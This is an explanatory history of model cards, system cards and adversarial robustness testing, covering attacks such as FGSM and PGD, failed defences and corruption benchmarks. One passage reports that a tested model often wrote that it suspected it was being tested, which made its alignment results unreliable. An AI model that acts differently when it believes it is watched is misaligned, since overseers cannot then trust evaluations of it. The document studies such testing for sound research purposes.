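# Model cards, system cards and robustness tests: how AI developers came to document and test their models

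## What model cards, system cards and robustness tests are for

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a trained AI model. It describes the model's purpose, how the developer evaluated it, the results and the model's limits. Model cards date from 2018. A system card covers a whole deployed AI system, including the safeguards outside the model. Meta published its first system card in 2022, and since 2023 the term has usually meant the safety report that a developer publishes at release. Robustness tests measure how well a model keeps working when its inputs are unusual, or when somebody has altered or chosen them to make it fail. Researchers were already attacking spam filters with such inputs in 2004.

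Model cards, system cards and robustness tests all exist because the people who buy, regulate or live with AI systems can rarely tell how well those systems work.

### The model and the system around it

To train a model, a developer runs a learning procedure over a large collection of examples. The procedure adjusts the model's many numerical parameters until the outputs are mostly right. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a present-day neural-network model as its trained parameters together with its architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that use those parameters. A system is the model plus other parts, including an interface for inputs and outputs. In a chatbot, the other parts might be the chat window, the filters that block some requests and answers, the operator's standing instructions to the model, and monitoring for misuse.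 Usage policies also belong with these parts, although they are rules and not software.

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes models from systems in the same way. A model needs further components, such as a user interface, before it counts as a system. According to European Commission guidance, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) usually count as systems because they have some kind of interface.

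Sun and colleagues collected 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model", and found that many were vague about where one ends and the other begins. They also describe disputes that depended on this boundary. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.5, the model then behind the service. OpenAI got the service back by adding disclosures, which changed the system, but the disputed data may have stayed embedded in the model. A look at the ChatGPT website would have missed that problem. In the reverse situation, a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. The court did not blame the underlying model because it found that components of the app had drawn out the behaviour, which a test of the model alone could have missed.

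An outsider can learn very little about a model by inspecting it or watching a demonstration. The model is a file of numbers, and a buyer can't tell from them how well it will work on a dark-skinned face in poor light. A demonstration shows the cases the seller picked. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that the systematic errors in commercial face detection and similar products were discovered only after the products were in use. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and her collaborators went on to measure how much more often such products failed on darker-skinned women.

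Buyers of child-safety software are still in this position, according to François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*. Vendors build detectors for new child abuse images in two ways. Some train a model on confirmed abuse material. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, which can miss an image if the child's face is out of view or the nudity is not explicit. An engineer choosing a tool for a platform typically cannot find out which method a vendor used, let alone the tool's error rates. François and colleagues also say that organisations routinely give up on such tools because they cannot evaluate them. The problem is easy to recognise, but this last claim rests on their own experience, without a count, and Mitchell, who co-invented model cards, is hardly neutral about their value.

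People affected by a model's output are even further removed. The European Commission's examples of high-risk AI include systems that assess whether somebody can get a certain medical treatment, a job or a loan to buy an apartment, and systems that police use to assess the risk that somebody will commit a crime. The applicant does not choose the model and may never even see its interface.

### A smile detector, an Instagram feed and a spam filter

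Mitchell and colleagues wrote a sample model card for a small model that detects smiles in photographs. They gave its intended uses as things like finding the smiling pictures in an album or describing a photo to a blind person, and they marked it as unsuitable for working out what people feel. They then reported its errors separately by age and gender, a practice known as disaggregated evaluation. When the model labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than it was for other groups, and it overlooked more of the real smiles of men in general. The card also carries the admission that the test data had no labels for race or skin type. A photo-album company could read all this and reasonably go ahead. A company that wanted to score the moods of job applicants would find that the developers had ruled out its use in advance. (The full template has nine parts, which belong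 to the history of the proposal.)

A model card of this kind suits a model that does one job by itself, but many models are parts of larger systems. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that predicts what is in a picture, which could be used in a system that flags harmful content or in one that recommends posts. Readers could not learn which from documentation of the classifier. Meta therefore wrote its pilot system card about Instagram's feed ranking as a whole, which orders unseen posts from accounts a person follows by how likely that person is to be interested in them. It wanted both experts and ordinary users to understand the card. It also conceded that such a card goes out of date as the system changes, and that too much detail could help attackers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published a year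 later, was closer to a safety report.

For robustness tests the everyday example is the spam filter. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, describe how spammers misspelled the words that filters had learned to distrust and padded their messages with innocent ones, and how in 2005 they began putting the whole message inside an attached picture. A robustness test runs such tricks against the filter before the spammers do. Biggio and Roli illustrate the value of this with two hypothetical classifiers. One is more accurate on ordinary inputs, but as the simulated attack grows stronger its accuracy drops below that of its rival. A buyer with only the ordinary accuracy figures would have chosen the one that breaks. (Later researchers found that tiny, deliberate changes to an image could do the same to deep neural networks; they called the results adversarial examples.)

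Model cards, system cards and robustness tests become tools of governance when they give people outside the development team something to act on. A robustness test can't do this if its results stay inside the company, however good the engineering. Mitchell and colleagues expected model cards to help organisations decide whether to adopt a model, developers compare models, policymakers learn how a system might fail people, and affected individuals pursue remedies. A stated limit on use is also a kind of commitment, because a customer or a court can compare it with what the developer sold. Knowing about a weakness is useful even when nobody can fix the model. François and colleagues note that a platform that knows its classifier does badly on certain images can send those images to human reviewers.

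Governments particularly need such evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" they face. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Published tests and documentation are among the few ways to get evidence before the harm occurs.

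### Disclosing, testing and deciding

A single system card may contain test results, a description of the product and the developer's reasons for releasing it, so readers can easily confuse testing, disclosing and deciding. Testing produces evidence about a model or system. Disclosing shares some or all of that evidence with outsiders. Deciding means choosing what to do about the model or system, such as releasing, buying, restricting or forbidding it.

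An evaluation is a repeatable test of what a model can do or tends to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "benchmark" to mean a standardised evaluation, typically a fixed set of questions or tasks that lets anyone score different models in the same way. One popular benchmark measures how reliably a model completes software engineering tasks, sorted by how long they take human professionals. Red teaming is an organised attempt by testers to make a system fail or cause harm before others do. Red-teamers change their approach as they learn what works, so they can find faults that nobody thought to put into a benchmark, but the outcome depends on their skill. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists tester expertise among the things that make results hard to compare across studies. It also describes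 randomised controlled trials, in which researchers randomly give some people access to an AI system and withhold it from others, then measure the difference in how they perform. These trials come closer to what regulators usually want to know, because a high benchmark score does not show that anyone can do more with the model than without it.

A developer can do one of these jobs well and another badly. It can test thoroughly and publish nothing, or publish a polished card based on poor tests. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones. They called the model card one transparency tool among many, including outside audits and adversarial testing. The Singapore Consensus document describes evaluations of model capabilities in 2026 as almost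 ubiquitous but greatly varying in rigour.

Even when testing and disclosure are honest, readers may learn more about the test than about whether to trust the model. The Singapore document reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and noticed that the model often wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its results could not provide reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was, that is, whether it would behave as its developers intended.

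Decisions also require value judgments that tests can't provide. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a surveillance system that picks out people. Its operator wants few misses, while the people under surveillance want few false alarms, and moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error usually increases the other. A card can report both error rates and which one the developer favoured, but someone still has to choose between them. In the original design, the main choice comes before the card. Mitchell and colleagues meant it to accompany a model only after a careful review had found that the foreseeable benefits outweighed the foreseeable risks.

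### Fairness, safety and security research

Three research communities had reasons to want such tools between 2016 and 2018, and they were afraid of different things.

Fairness researchers worried about harm that was already happening. Companies and public bodies were using trained models in policing, medicine, education and hiring, and the models made more mistakes about some groups than others, often groups that had suffered discrimination before. The researchers' community gathered around the FAT* conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, which began in 2018 and is now called FAccT. Mitchell and colleagues presented model cards there in January 2019.

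AI safety researchers worried about accidents, and some also worried about catastrophe. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) defined an accident as a case in which a system designed for a particular task produced harmful and unexpected results. They used the example of an imaginary cleaning robot that might stick a wet mop into an electrical outlet while experimenting, switch off its own vision so that it found no messes to clean, or carry habits from the office to a factory floor where they were dangerous. That last problem, robustness to inputs unlike the training data, was one of their five research priorities. They thought that talk of superintelligent machines tended towards needless speculation, so they kept to problems that engineers could study at the time. Others in the field did not limit themselves to such problems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards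 Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety back to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky and their arguments about human extinction.

Security researchers assumed that a model would face an opponent. Biggio and Roli date their field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a simple filter and leave it readable. By 2006 others were asking whether machine learning was suitable at all when someone was trying to defeat it. They feared that a company would install a learning system as a defence and find that it was the weakest part of its security. In 2017 Biggio and Roli were also a little irritated by newcomers who dated the field from the attacks on deep networks and rediscovered known results.

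The communities shared employers and some people. The model card proposal had nine authors, eight of whom worked at Google. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had six, including three at Google Brain, one of the company's research groups. The ninth model card author, Inioluwa Deborah Raji of the University of Toronto, later wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) with Roel Dobbe. It compares each of three problems from the safety agenda with a real-world case to see what the original framing had left out.

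Measurements of the gap between the communities should be read with some care. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, a broader category that includes fairness research. However, they sorted papers by keywords, and by the same method 51% of researchers with at least two papers counted as mixed. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers and used a language model to classify the 3,536 whose full text they could retrieve. It classified 95.4% of those as showing "disengagement" from the other field. For most papers that probably means silence rather than hostility, since a paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest engagement score, and only 32 papers qualified as openly confrontational. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh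 also found that both fields were concerned with transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, which are roughly the concerns that model cards and system cards address. Neither study provides much evidence about 2016 to 2018, and neither gives security research its own category. Roytburg and Miller treat AI security as related to AI safety and as adapting its concerns to present-day systems, which is odd because the security field has papers from 2004.

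### Whether the tools came from AI safety

That classification matters because people often credit AI safety research with all of these tools, perhaps because the tools are now grouped with safety work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, lists developers' model cards and system cards among the materials for assessing a country's capacity for red teaming and safety auditing. But a tool's present use is weak evidence of where it came from, and the tools may have different origins.

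Whether robustness testing counts as safety research also depends on how broadly "safety" is defined. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues for a broad definition. Its review of 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, found that attacks on models and defences against them formed a distinct cluster within AI safety research, alongside a good deal of work on noisy or unusual data. By that definition, robustness testing has long been safety research. The finding is partly a result of the search terms, which included "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", although the review excluded papers that gave no safety-related motive. Amodei and colleagues used a narrower definition in 2016. They included robustness to unfamiliar inputs in their own agenda, and listed security, fairness and transparency as closely related and sometimes overlapping problems that other people were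 working on.

Even a single publication can change what it covers from one year to the next. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy and copyright, but Bengio and colleagues left them out in 2026 to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. One of the omitted topics, bias, is what the separate results for each group in a model card are meant to expose.

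## 2013 to 2021: how robustness tests developed

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that deep neural networks often give different answers for two images that look identical. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they could find a tiny, deliberate change that produced a wrong answer. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

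Szegedy and colleagues treated the problem as a search. They took an image x, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network assign that label to x + r. This is usually too hard to solve exactly, so they minimised a simpler quantity while keeping every pixel within its normal range:

$$c\,|r| + \mathrm{loss}(x + r,\; l)$$

The term c|r| penalises large changes. The loss term measures how far the network's output is from the chosen wrong label, so reducing it moves the output towards that label. The researchers then searched for a value of c that gave a small change that still made the network choose the wrong label. They altered randomly chosen photographs so that AlexNet, a well-known image network from 2012, classified every one as an ostrich.

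Random noise reduces a network's accuracy much less than deliberate changes do. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still classified about half of them correctly. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. A tester who only adds random noise to images could therefore wrongly conclude that a network is robust.

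The same altered image could also fool other networks, including ones with a different design or different training images. This is a security risk because an attacker can build a substitute network, find adversarial examples for it and try them on a target that the attacker cannot inspect. In these early experiments, images made to fool one of several models for handwritten digits caused errors in another in 2% to 87% of cases, depending on the pair. For one pair of small networks the figure was 20%, whereas random noise of a larger average size caused no errors.

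### The one-step attack

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the original image as a list of numbers, y is its correct label and θ stands for the network's parameters. J measures the error that training reduces. The gradient of J with respect to x gives the direction and steepness with which the error rises for each number in the image. The sign function keeps only the direction, so the attack moves every number up or down by the same small amount ε, whichever increases the error. Developers already compute gradients to train networks, so the attack takes little computing power.

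Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known example is a photograph of a panda. According to *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the network classified the original as a panda with 57.7% confidence and the attacked version as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, though people could not tell the two apart. The attack used an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arose because deep networks were too linear. Other researchers had suspected that the networks were extremely nonlinear, with outputs that could bend sharply between one training example and the next. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If it has n inputs and weights of average size m, an attacker can move every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the small effects add up to shift the output by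 ε × m × n.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three for each pixel. If the weights average 0.01 in size, changing each value by 0.007 in the direction that raises the output shifts it by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. In a simple yes-or-no classifier (a logistic regression), that shift can raise the estimated probability from 1% to over 99%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically shift the output by about 0.03 if every weight had a size of 0.01.

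Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% under the attack. A deeper network got 89.4% of altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. These results show that linearity is enough to produce adversarial examples, but they are weaker evidence that it fully explains them in deep networks, and researchers have continued to propose other explanations.

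Because the attack took little computation, it also made adversarial training practical as a defence. In adversarial training, a developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues had tried this on a small scale, but their search for adversarial examples was too slow for wide use. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network with equal weight on its errors on ordinary and attacked images, and its error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86% to 90%.

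The 17.9% looks impressive, but Goodfellow and colleagues had used the same attack for training and testing.

### From one attack to the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wanted a network that would resist every attack of a certain kind, including attacks that nobody had thought of. They wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

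$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. S is the set of changes the attacker may make to an image, such as all those that move no pixel value by more than ε. For each image, the attacker picks the change δ from S that makes the error L as large as possible. 𝔼 is the average of this worst-case error over images and their labels. The developer then picks the parameters θ that make the average as small as possible. If the worst-case error is close to zero, no permitted change will fool the network.

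Computing the exact worst case for a large network is usually impossible. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which repeats the one-step attack in many small steps and moves the image back within the permitted limits whenever a step takes it outside. They ran this attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final errors were all similar, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They acknowledged that their search might have missed a few much more harmful changes.

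They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. With ordinary training, their network got 95.2% of the unaltered test pictures right. Robust training lowered this to 87.3%, and the network got only 45.8% right under their hardest attack, which could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The 45.8% is the network's robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. The results on handwritten digits were far better, at 98.8% for unaltered images and 89.3% under attack.

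Measured robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attack. On CIFAR-10, the same robustly trained network classified 56.1% of images correctly under the one-step attack, 50.0% under an attack with seven smaller steps and 45.8% under one with twenty. A stronger attack can only lower the figure, so each result is an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy.

Mądry and colleagues also found that networks trained against the one-step attack had no real resistance to the repeated version when ε was large, because they had learned to handle only a narrow set of altered images. Goodfellow's 17.9% error rate therefore looks much less reassuring. Robust training worked better on larger networks, while some small ones gave every image the same label. Mądry and colleagues concluded that secure networks were "within reach", although they called the CIFAR-10 results far from satisfactory.

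### What the attacker knows and may change

A claim that a model is robust means little unless it specifies what the model is robust against. Security researchers call this specification a threat model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divided it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They wrote that nobody can properly test a robustness claim without a threat model, because either no experiment could disprove the claim or a trivial one could.

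An attacker may want a model to make any mistake or a specific one. A malware author, for example, wants a detector to classify a malicious program as harmless and gains nothing from the opposite error.

Test results depend heavily on how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box test the attacker knows everything about it, including its parameters, while in a black-box test the attacker has no access to its internals and may only be able to send inputs and see outputs. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 50.0% of images correctly under a seven-step white-box attack. Its accuracy rose to 64.2% when they prepared the same attack on a separately trained copy of the network, and to 86.0% when that copy had received only ordinary training. A vendor could truthfully report only the 86.0% and mislead a customer about how well the network withstands a white-box attack.

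Carlini and colleagues recommended assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. They took this from cryptography, where designers publish their algorithms and keep only the keys secret, because a leaked key is easier to replace than a whole method. By this standard, a defence may keep secret the new random choices it makes each time it runs, but not a fixed list of numbers that it always adds to its output, because an attacker can work out the list by comparing outputs.

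Limits on what the attacker may change are harder to justify. Most of the research allowed only small changes to pixel values, because such changes rarely alter what a picture shows. Real attackers often have no reason to keep their changes small. A malicious program can look nothing like the original as long as it still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues accepted that the small-change model was highly limited, but defended it as useful and precisely defined. They argued that a model that fails this test will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. They also doubted a popular scenario in which an attacker makes a self-driving car misread a road sign, because few attackers would have a financial motive to do this.

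Attacking a system is a useful test even when the tester doesn't expect an attacker. Carlini and colleagues gave the example of a system that fails once in a billion runs. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure. A deliberate search is more likely to find it, and if a determined search finds nothing, the system is less likely to fail by accident.

### Defences that failed on retesting

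By 2018 researchers were publishing defences that seemed to resist even the repeated attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) retested nine of these defences, all from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. The developers of all nine had claimed white-box robustness. Seven shared a weakness, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh partly.

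The developers had not tested these defences properly. Strong attacks follow the gradient, which shows how to change an input to increase the model's error. A defence can make the gradient useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples. The attack then fails, and the developer mistakes its failure for proof of robustness. Athalye and colleagues called this problem obfuscated gradients.

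One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, turned each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Because the encoded value changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran images through the real encoding but substituted a smooth function when calculating the gradient. The result was slightly wrong but accurate enough to use in an attack.

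Another defence resized each image by a random amount and added a border in a random position. A change that fooled the network with the image in one position could fail in another. The defence's developers had considered an attack that covered a much larger set of random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random choices, and their attack succeeded on every image.

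PixelDefend, a third defence, used a second network to turn each input into a more typical image before classification. Its developers thought that attacking both networks together would be too difficult, partly because the gradient shrank to almost nothing over so many calculations. The smooth-substitute trick also worked against PixelDefend.

| Defence | Test images | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy in the retest |
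|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and borders | ImageNet (large photographs) | 32.8% | 0% |
| Rebuilding images from clean patches, and similar changes | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% |

Adversarial training was the main defence that held up in the retest. Adding thermometer encoding had appeared to raise its accuracy under attack to 80%, but in the retest the combination did worse than adversarial training alone. The only other defence that held up had a much lower reported accuracy under attack, about 16%.

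The retest was fair in that Athalye and colleagues kept to the limits each defence's developers had set, so they refuted the original claims rather than just showing that a stronger attacker would win. The count of seven is perhaps a little harsh, since it includes a method for detecting adversarial examples that its developers said they had not meant as a defence. The sample left out two defences with mathematical guarantees and one whose developers claimed only black-box security.

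Defences that come with proofs avoid some of these problems. A proof can establish that no change below a certain size will fool the network on a given image, even with attacks invented later. But Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that such proofs covered only the specific images examined and usually required a specially designed network. The best unproven defences also appeared to tolerate far larger changes, although the 2018 retests had shown that apparent robustness could be misleading.

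### Checklists and standard attacks

Some of the broken defences had shown warning signs in their developers' own results. Against thermometer encoding, adversarial examples generated on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. A white-box attacker has full access to the model and can do everything an outsider can, so the white-box attack must have been working badly.

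Both Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into routine checks:

- An attack with many steps should succeed more often than one with a single step.
- Attacks should succeed more often as the permitted change grows.
- With no limit on the change, an attack should always succeed, since the attacker can replace the whole image.
- Random search should not find adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.

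Mądry and colleagues had already caught an error of this kind. In 2015 Uri Shaham and colleagues reported 70% accuracy against an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same grey square, so no classifier could be right 70% of the time. Shaham and colleagues had tested only against the one-step attack. Goodfellow, who invented that attack, was among those who warned in 2019 against using it as the only test of a defence.

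Carlini wrote the checklist with eight others, including Athalye, who had broken defences, and Mądry, who had helped build one that lasted. They ask developers to state a precise threat model and report ordinary accuracy as well as robust accuracy. Developers should also publish their code and trained models, partly because rebuilding the defences for the 2018 retests took five times as long as attacking them. Most importantly, developers should design a new attack for each new defence, using everything they know about how it works, rather than rely on the default settings of existing attacks, which were tuned to older defences.

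Carlini and colleagues warned readers not to follow the checklist mindlessly and called its items neither necessary nor sufficient. They thought a useless defence could probably satisfy every item, and they pointed out that Mądry and colleagues' work, among the strongest available, did not satisfy them all. This makes robustness testing hard to turn into a standard procedure. A regulator or customer can check whether a developer ran certain tests, but it is much harder to check whether the developer tried seriously to break the model.

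Even the way a developer combines results from different attacks can hide a weakness. Suppose one attack fools the network on half of the test images and a different attack fools it on the other half. The network's accuracy is 50% against either attack alone, but 0% against an attacker who can choose between them for each image. Carlini and colleagues therefore asked developers to count an image as safe only if no attack on it succeeds.

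*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, introduced AutoAttack, which builds this rule into a standard test. It combines four attacks and takes the worst result for each image. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their step sizes automatically. A third looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradients. The settings stay the same for every model and dataset, so a developer can't make a defence look good by tuning the attacks badly. Croce, Hein and others used AutoAttack as the basis for RobustBench, a public ranking of defences.

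Fixed settings make scores comparable, but they conflict with Carlini and colleagues' main advice to adapt the attack to the defence. A low AutoAttack score is good evidence that a model is weak, but a high score is less conclusive because a new defence may resist these four attacks and fail against others. AutoAttack therefore works best as a minimum standard.

Software toolkits made such tests easier to run. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes CleverHans, a library that lets a researcher run the one-step attack with a single command. Carlini and colleagues recommended CleverHans and a similar library, Foolbox, to people evaluating defences. IBM produced another library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology built Dioptra, a platform for running such tests. Toolkits save work and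 help researchers reproduce each other's results, but they also make it easy to run only a weak attack with its default settings.

### Tests without an attacker

Many failures of deployed models involve no attacker and happen because the world differs from the training data, a problem researchers call distributional shift. Amodei and colleagues put this part of robustness on the AI safety agenda in 2016. They were especially worried about models that fail without warning. Some of them had seen speech recognition systems trained on clean recordings make many mistakes on noisy ones while reporting high confidence in the results. They also gave the hypothetical example of an office cleaning robot that has never encountered a pet and might try to wash one with soap.

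"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) set two goals for a model that meets unfamiliar inputs. The model should often perform well, and it should detect when it is performing badly so it can act cautiously or ask a person for help. For example, a medical classifier that is unsure of a wrong diagnosis can pass the case to a doctor, but if it is confident, the error may go unnoticed.

Statisticians already had a partial remedy for cases where the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. A developer can give more weight to the training examples that resemble the new inputs. Each example x gets the weight p*(x)/p₀(x), where p₀ describes the training data and p* the data the model receives in use. Amodei and colleagues saw two difficulties. When the two sets of data are very different, a few examples get enormous weights and the estimate becomes unreliable. And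 without correct answers for the new data, nobody can check that the right answers have stayed the same. If they have changed, the model may fail silently, which Amodei and colleagues wanted to prevent. They recommended testing models on data very unlike anything in their training, such as accented or noisy speech for a speech recogniser.

Researchers soon built public tests of this sort. For ImageNet-C, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich took the test photographs of ImageNet and damaged them in 15 ways that might happen in ordinary use, including blur, snow, fog and heavy compression. Each type of damage has five levels of severity. The main score is the mean corruption error:

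$$\mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

E is the model's error rate for damage of type c at severity s. The formula adds the error rates over the five severities, divides the sum by AlexNet's and averages the results over the 15 types. The division prevents the hardest types of damage from dominating the score. A model that makes half as many errors as AlexNet on every type scores 50%, and lower is better. The score compares a model's errors on damaged images only with AlexNet's errors on the same images, so a model can improve its score by becoming more accurate in general.

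Artificial damage does not reproduce many of the differences between places. WILDS, a collection of datasets that Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues assembled, uses differences that occur naturally. For example, a model may be trained to detect tumours in tissue images from some hospitals and then tested on images from a different hospital, or trained to identify animals in pictures from one set of wildlife cameras and tested on pictures from other cameras.

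For text, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues adapted an idea from software engineering, where programmers test each function of a program separately. Their method, CheckList, has three types of test. Minimum functionality tests use simple cases to check a single skill, such as whether a model that rates opinions treats "not good" as negative. Invariance tests make a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city's name with another in a hotel review. Directional expectation tests make a change that should move the answer in a known direction. For example, adding a complaint to the review should not make its rating more positive. Invariance tests are the most similar to adversarial examples, which also involve harmless changes that produce different answers. However, readers can easily see what CheckList changed, so a failure is easy to understand.

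In their checklist, Carlini and colleagues recommend that developers of general-purpose defences test them against rotated images, random noise and Hendrycks and Dietterich's types of damage, as well as deliberate attacks.

### Robustness on the safety agenda

The two kinds of test came together in the safety literature in 2021. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) listed four research problems: robustness, monitoring, alignment and the wider risks of how people handle AI systems. Robustness, the first, covered both rare events and deliberate attacks. The 2016 agenda had left deliberate attacks to security researchers.

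The authors' backgrounds help to explain the change. Hendrycks had built ImageNet-C, Carlini had spent years breaking defences, and John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt had both worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* described robustness as a long-standing challenge. By then researchers in machine learning and security had already developed the attacks, the threat models and the main measures of success. The safety researchers mostly added a reason to care about extreme cases and criticism of how narrow the existing tests were.

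Hendrycks and colleagues gave the "flash crash" of 2010 as an extreme case. Automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market conditions and wiped out about a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. Rare cases also occur in everyday life. For example, a driver may have to ignore a stop sign because it is on somebody's shirt, or because a traffic officer is holding it upside down. The researchers thought that more data would not cover all of these cases, and pointed out that driving systems trained on petabytes of data still failed on rare road scenes. They wanted tests with conditions strange enough to be difficult for people as well.

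They also wanted tests for systems that act competently but pursue the wrong goal. For example, a digital assistant might know how to book a flight with a credit card but choose the wrong destination. A test that only counts misclassified pictures cannot reveal this kind of failure, which became a more pressing concern once developers began to sell chatbots and agents.

Hendrycks and colleagues were less patient with research on deliberate attacks than Carlini and his co-authors had been two years earlier, although Carlini co-wrote both papers. They complained that researchers were still concentrating on small pixel changes. Someone trying to get a film past a copyright detector, for example, can rotate or visibly distort the picture. They asked for research on visible attacks and on attacks whose form the defender does not know in advance. They also suggested making the defender's position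 more realistic. A self-driving car, for example, has several cameras, and an image altered to fool one may not match what the others record.

Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that training models against a worst-case attacker would also prepare them for rare accidents, but this was more a suggestion than a finding. Adversarial training usually covers changes within a small, precise limit, and an upside-down stop sign is well outside that limit.

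Later safety research kept both subjects but did not fully merge them. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) still describes many AI safety problems, including distributional shift, as ones without an adversary. It extends the idea to changes in the model, recommending that a developer who adapts a model to a new task make sure its safety features survive. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), published nearly ten years after Amodei and colleagues connected the two subjects, matches particular causes of distributional shift with particular safety problems and proposes that researchers adapt methods from one field for use in the other.

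Adversarial examples for images also remain an open problem, even as the EU's AI Act makes robustness a legal requirement for high-risk systems. Researchers have worked on attacks, defences and explanations for more than a decade. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) analyses the weakness mathematically in convolutional networks, a standard design for processing images.

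## 2018 and 2019: the model card is proposed

Buolamwini and Gebru showed in *Gender Shades* (2018) that commercial image classifiers also failed on unaltered photographs. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. The products made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but mislabeled between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women. Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, later co-wrote both a proposal for documenting datasets and the model card paper.

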